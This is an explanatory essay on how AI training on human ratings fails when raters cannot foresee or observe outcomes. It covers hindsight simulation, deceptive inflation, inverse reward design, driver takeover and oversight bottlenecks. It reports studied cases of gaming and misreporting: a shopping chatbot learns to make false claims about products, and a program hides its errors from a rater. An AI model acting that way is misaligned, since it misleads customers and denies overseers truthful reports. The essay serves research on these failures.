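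## What goes wrong when an AI system relies on people to foresee results?

A person who rates an AI system's advice usually has to do so before she knows how the advice will turn out, so her rating is partly a forecast. In Overcooked, by contrast, players see within a minute whether a plan has worked. Foresight also matters when someone writes a goal for a system that will later be used in situations she never thought of, and when a driver has to take over from a self-driving car at short notice.

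### Ratings as forecasts

Suppose developers use RLHF to train a shopping chatbot on ratings that customers give at the end of a conversation. The customers haven't yet used what they bought, and most of what they know about it came from the chatbot. Training can therefore raise the ratings either by improving the chatbot's advice or by making customers expect too much of their purchases.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give two definitions that separate these possibilities. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility that the customer expects after it. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts for her:

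*V*<sub>foresight</sub> = E<sub>*s*~*b*</sub>[*EU*(*s*, *z*)]

*V*<sub>hindsight</sub> = E<sub>*s*~*P*</sub>[*EU*(*s*, *z*)]

Here *s* is the state of the world when the conversation ends, *z* is the customer's state of mind, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) is the average utility that follows from them, given what she does next. The formulas differ only in their forecast of *s*. The first uses her own beliefs *b*, which depend on what the chatbot told her. The second uses the world model's prediction *P*, which doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her as long as developers keep the conversation out of that model's input.

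Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and the shop has none. An unsuitable television is worth −1 to her, the cheapest suitable one would be worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it falsely tells her that one of the televisions has 8K and she is 95% sure this is right, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, buys it and gets −1. A rater who shares her beliefs and follows the Boltzmann formula with *β* at 1 will prefer the false answer 71% of the time. If the rater learns the outcome of each answer before choosing, the true answer is preferred 73% of the time.

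### Training a shopping adviser

Liang and colleagues tested this on advisers built from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. The adviser could see every feature of three products. The customer could see at most their prices, and had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and the raters. As a rater, it compared conversations with two shops and chose the one with better service, producing 10,000 comparisons for training.

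In ordinary RLHF, the rater chose right after the conversations. In hindsight simulation, the researchers' alternative, the larger model simulated what happened next before the rater chose, such as the customer finding out whether her television had 8K. The researchers scored the result from −1 to 1. An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

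The table shows average results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to the same scale. PPO trains the adviser against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

| Training method | What raters saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
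| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation and outcome simulated by the adviser's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When raters saw only the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. Since nobody can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. Customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop at once. Showing raters simulated outcomes reversed the fall, even when the adviser's own, weaker model produced them, although the resulting utility of 0.18 is still modest.

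Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses. The shopping training also affected its answers on unrelated subjects. Its accuracy on a test of spotting made-up answers fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, and was 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

### Two hundred real customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping task. Half used a Llama-3-8B adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on simulated outcomes. All participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making their choice. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers decided whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

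| Adviser trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no sign that one adviser was serving its customers much worse. The study shows that the first adviser misled people about the products. But the participants were playing buyers, with a requirement chosen by the researchers and none of their own money at risk, so the study gives only a rough idea of how much real buyers would mind.

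### Simulated raters and simulated outcomes

No person rated any of the conversations used for training. To check the simulated raters, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and the model's choice matched the majority's every time. Ten pairs is a small sample, and a model that matched the majority on only 75% of all pairs would still get a perfect score about one time in eighteen. Majority votes also hide differences between people. In other tests of judgement, language models have behaved differently from people.

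Liang and colleagues acknowledge that training on simulated outcomes may still reward an adviser for concealing prices. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A ($950) and Option B ($770) both had them, but the adviser trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only Option A, and she bought it. When she later learned that her racks were adjustable, she had no reason to complain, because the simulation gave her no information about the dishwasher she hadn't bought.

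The argument that errors in the world model do little harm because the adviser's words can't influence them holds only when considering a single product. The adviser still influences which product the customer buys. If the simulation wrongly showed that a certain brand never broke down, training would favour advice that steered people to that brand.

Some consequences also arrive too late for any short simulation. Liang and colleagues proved that if raters see the outcomes of the next *N* steps, what they miss can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

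*γ*<sup>*N*+1</sup>(*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is the discount factor and the *r* terms are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose that each month brings a reward between 0 and 1, and *γ* is 0.9. After a year of outcomes, the rest can still matter by as much as 2.5, which is more than two perfect months. After five years, it can matter by only 0.02. A year may be ample for a television but not for a course that someone takes to change careers. The proof also assumes that the outcomes are correct.

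### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also misjudge something that has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a program that installs software while a rater reads its log. The program can suppress error messages, so a blank log may mean that an installation failed or that the program never tried.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 5 to the rater and appears in the log. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because someone will have to track down the hidden error later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the rater sees a blank log, she thinks a hidden failure and a skipped installation are equally likely, so she values it at −3.

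| What the program does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

RLHF would train this program to hide its errors unless the rater was suspicious enough of blank logs. If she thought that more than two thirds of them concealed a failure, she would rate a blank log below a visible error, and training would no longer reward hiding errors.

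Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a program gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of his weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work he has done, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. A program might fill its log with details that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues proved that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and RLHF selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults. Their proof assumes that the rater is Boltzmann-rational apart from what she can't see, an assumption they consider optimistic.

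A developer who knew what the rater believed could correct for it, but only partly. In the same example, the rater's feedback shows that she values a blank log at −3. If the developer knows that she finds the two explanations equally likely, the developer can infer only that their values average −3. She might value hidden failures at −6 and skipped installations at 0, or the other way round, and more ratings of blank logs would not show which.

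In small tests with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, but they attribute one of these to luck because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case would be ambiguous. They also proved that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause at most small errors in the inferred values, but only where no such ambiguity remains.

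These tests gave the developer exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs about everything that might have happened, which nobody has in practice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a few features. The true value of an episode and the rater's estimate of it are then

true value = Σ *λ<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>*  and  rater's estimate = Σ *ε<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>*

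where *R<sub>i</sub>* is how much she values feature *i*, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how far the feature was really present, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is how far she believes it was. In an experiment from 2017, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when it was only in front of it. Suppose a rater gives such a video 10 points because she believes the hand has grasped the ball. Ordinary training rewards the position of the hand. A system that knew her belief would conclude that grasping is worth 10 and that this attempt was worth nothing.

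The rater's features have to vary enough for this to work. If she always believed that the ball was both grasped and undamaged, her scores couldn't show which she cared about. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply a set of features rich enough to include the rater's own, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

### A goal as evidence of what its author had in mind

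Developers sometimes write a reward function themselves instead of learning it from ratings. They then have to foresee every situation in which the system will use it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she was thinking about. They assume that

*P*(*r*<sub>written</sub> | *r*<sub>true</sub>) ∝ exp(*βV*)

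where *V* is how well a robot pursuing the written reward would do in the designer's test setting, judged by the true reward. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to the act of writing a reward function.

Suppose Alice builds a robot to cross yards that contain dirt and grass. Her reward function gives 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each square of dirt and −2 for each square of grass. In her test yard, the robot can cross four squares of dirt or three of grass, and the reward function sends it over the dirt. Later it enters a yard with lava, which she never thought of, so her reward function gives lava 0. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava and scores 7. A detour over seven squares of dirt scores 3. If the robot takes the reward function literally, it drives into the lava.

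A robot using inverse reward design first works out what Alice's reward function shows about each terrain. If grass is really worth −2, the dirt route in the test yard is better by 2, and with *β* at 1 she had an 88% chance of writing a reward function that led to it. If grass is really worth 0, the grass route is better by 4, and that chance was only 2%. If the two values seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot can now be 98% sure that grass is worth −2. The test yard contained no lava, so Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward function whether lava was worth 0, −2 or −50. The direct route could therefore be worth 7, 3 or −93, while the detour is worth 3, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

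Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method in simulated yards where 5% of the squares were lava. A robot using it drove into lava less often than one that took its reward function literally. The method also helped when the robot had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. The task was much harder when a program first sorted every square into one of the known terrains, partly because the program could mistake lava for the target.

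Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that would turn out to be good. If the new yard had a smooth path that Alice would have loved, the robot would go round that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their model treats a designer's mistakes as random, although they may be systematic, and they did not test it with human designers.

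The method also depends on knowing which situations Alice had in mind. If the test yard had contained lava that she never noticed, the robot could wrongly conclude that she had considered it and didn't mind. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes this less likely by having designers write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot combines these as evidence about a single true reward function, so a designer has to think about only one environment at a time. The paper reports that this made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance.

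### Returning control to a person

A self-driving car that hands over to its driver relies on him to understand, within seconds, a situation the car has been handling. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control after a prompt, at 70 miles per hour and with no emergency. Drivers who had nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers who had been reading took between about 3 and 21 seconds, and were slower on the whole. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

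Drivers react faster in an emergency, but they may take hold of the wheel before they understand what is happening. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, warned drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached a hazard. Drivers given 5 seconds acted sooner but generally handled the hazard worse. A designer who measured only reaction times could conclude that the shorter warning was better.

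To decide whether to hand over control, a self-driving car needs an estimate of how likely the driver is to understand the situation in time. Suppose the car has an 80% chance of getting past some roadworks safely. The driver has a 95% chance if he understands the situation when he takes over and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Handing over is safer only if the probability that he understands is above about 73%. A car that based this decision on how well he drives when alert would always hand over, even when he had just looked up from a book. It is usually better to detect the roadworks earlier, since each extra second of warning makes the driver more likely to be ready.

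### Bottlenecks in human supervision

People who supervise AI systems face similar demands, often without anything as visible as roadworks to judge by. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), name five bottlenecks:

- judgements that are biased and change with the context
- values that differ from person to person and are open to dispute
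- too little attention and time for everything that needs checking
- difficulty working out what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to tell whether the work is correct

The fourth problem is closest to the trouble with the dishwasher, where the customer would have had to consider what else she could have bought before she could object to the advice. The third makes a sudden handover dangerous, and it gets worse as systems produce more for people to check. Unlike the others, the second would remain even with better foresight, because two people who knew exactly what a decision would lead to could still disagree about whether to make it.

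Psychologists have studied biases and shortcuts in human judgement for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions that irrelevant alternatives change people's preferences, that the first number people see pulls their later estimates towards it, and that people satisfice, ending a search once they find an option that is good enough. The proposal adds that researchers have rarely applied this work to the ratings of free-form text that AI developers collect.

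The fifth bottleneck matters most when a system knows more than its supervisor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not show that work is correct on research tasks that are hard to check, and that training on approval is therefore not enough. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research. If one of these systems wrongly concluded that another AI system was safe, developers might release that system before anyone found the mistake.

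Some remedies have obvious drawbacks. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether giving raters more time would help, given that they would produce fewer ratings. It notes that people should ideally decide quickly on both very hard and very easy questions, because extra thought changes little in either case. It also asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings. This could backfire in the shopping experiment, where the customer was 95% sure of something false.

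Another idea is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In earlier experiments with people as the debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. AISI reports that researchers proposed cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but that more recent experiments with people haven't used it.

### Knowing what people cannot foresee

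Critch and Krueger warned that detailed models of people could be used to manipulate them. The installation example shows why this risk is hard to separate from the benefit. A developer who learns that a rater attributes half of all blank logs to hidden failures can use this to interpret her feedback. Because that share is below two thirds, the developer can also infer that hiding errors will fool her.

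Keeping such models secret would not be enough to prevent manipulation. The adviser in the shopping experiment had no explicit model of what customers could check, yet training on their ratings led it to make false claims about the features they couldn't check. A developer who refused to model people's limits but still trained on their first impressions could build a manipulative system by accident.

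The most direct safeguard is to stop rewarding the system for making a good impression. Liang and colleagues do this by showing raters the outcome and keeping the adviser's words out of the model that predicts that outcome. Lang and colleagues mention two other safeguards. Developers could pay for a small number of ratings by people who see everything that happened, and combine them with cheaper ratings by people who don't. They could also let raters question the system about what they can't see, but researchers don't yet know how to make sure it reports what it has detected. When the feedback has several possible interpretations, the system can act cautiously, as the robot does near lava.

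These safeguards all depend on the developer wanting to avoid manipulating people. A shop that profits from selling unsuitable televisions has no reason to show raters the outcome, and its customers' first ratings won't reveal that the televisions are unsuitable. An outside inspector would need evidence from after the sale, such as how many customers returned their televisions.
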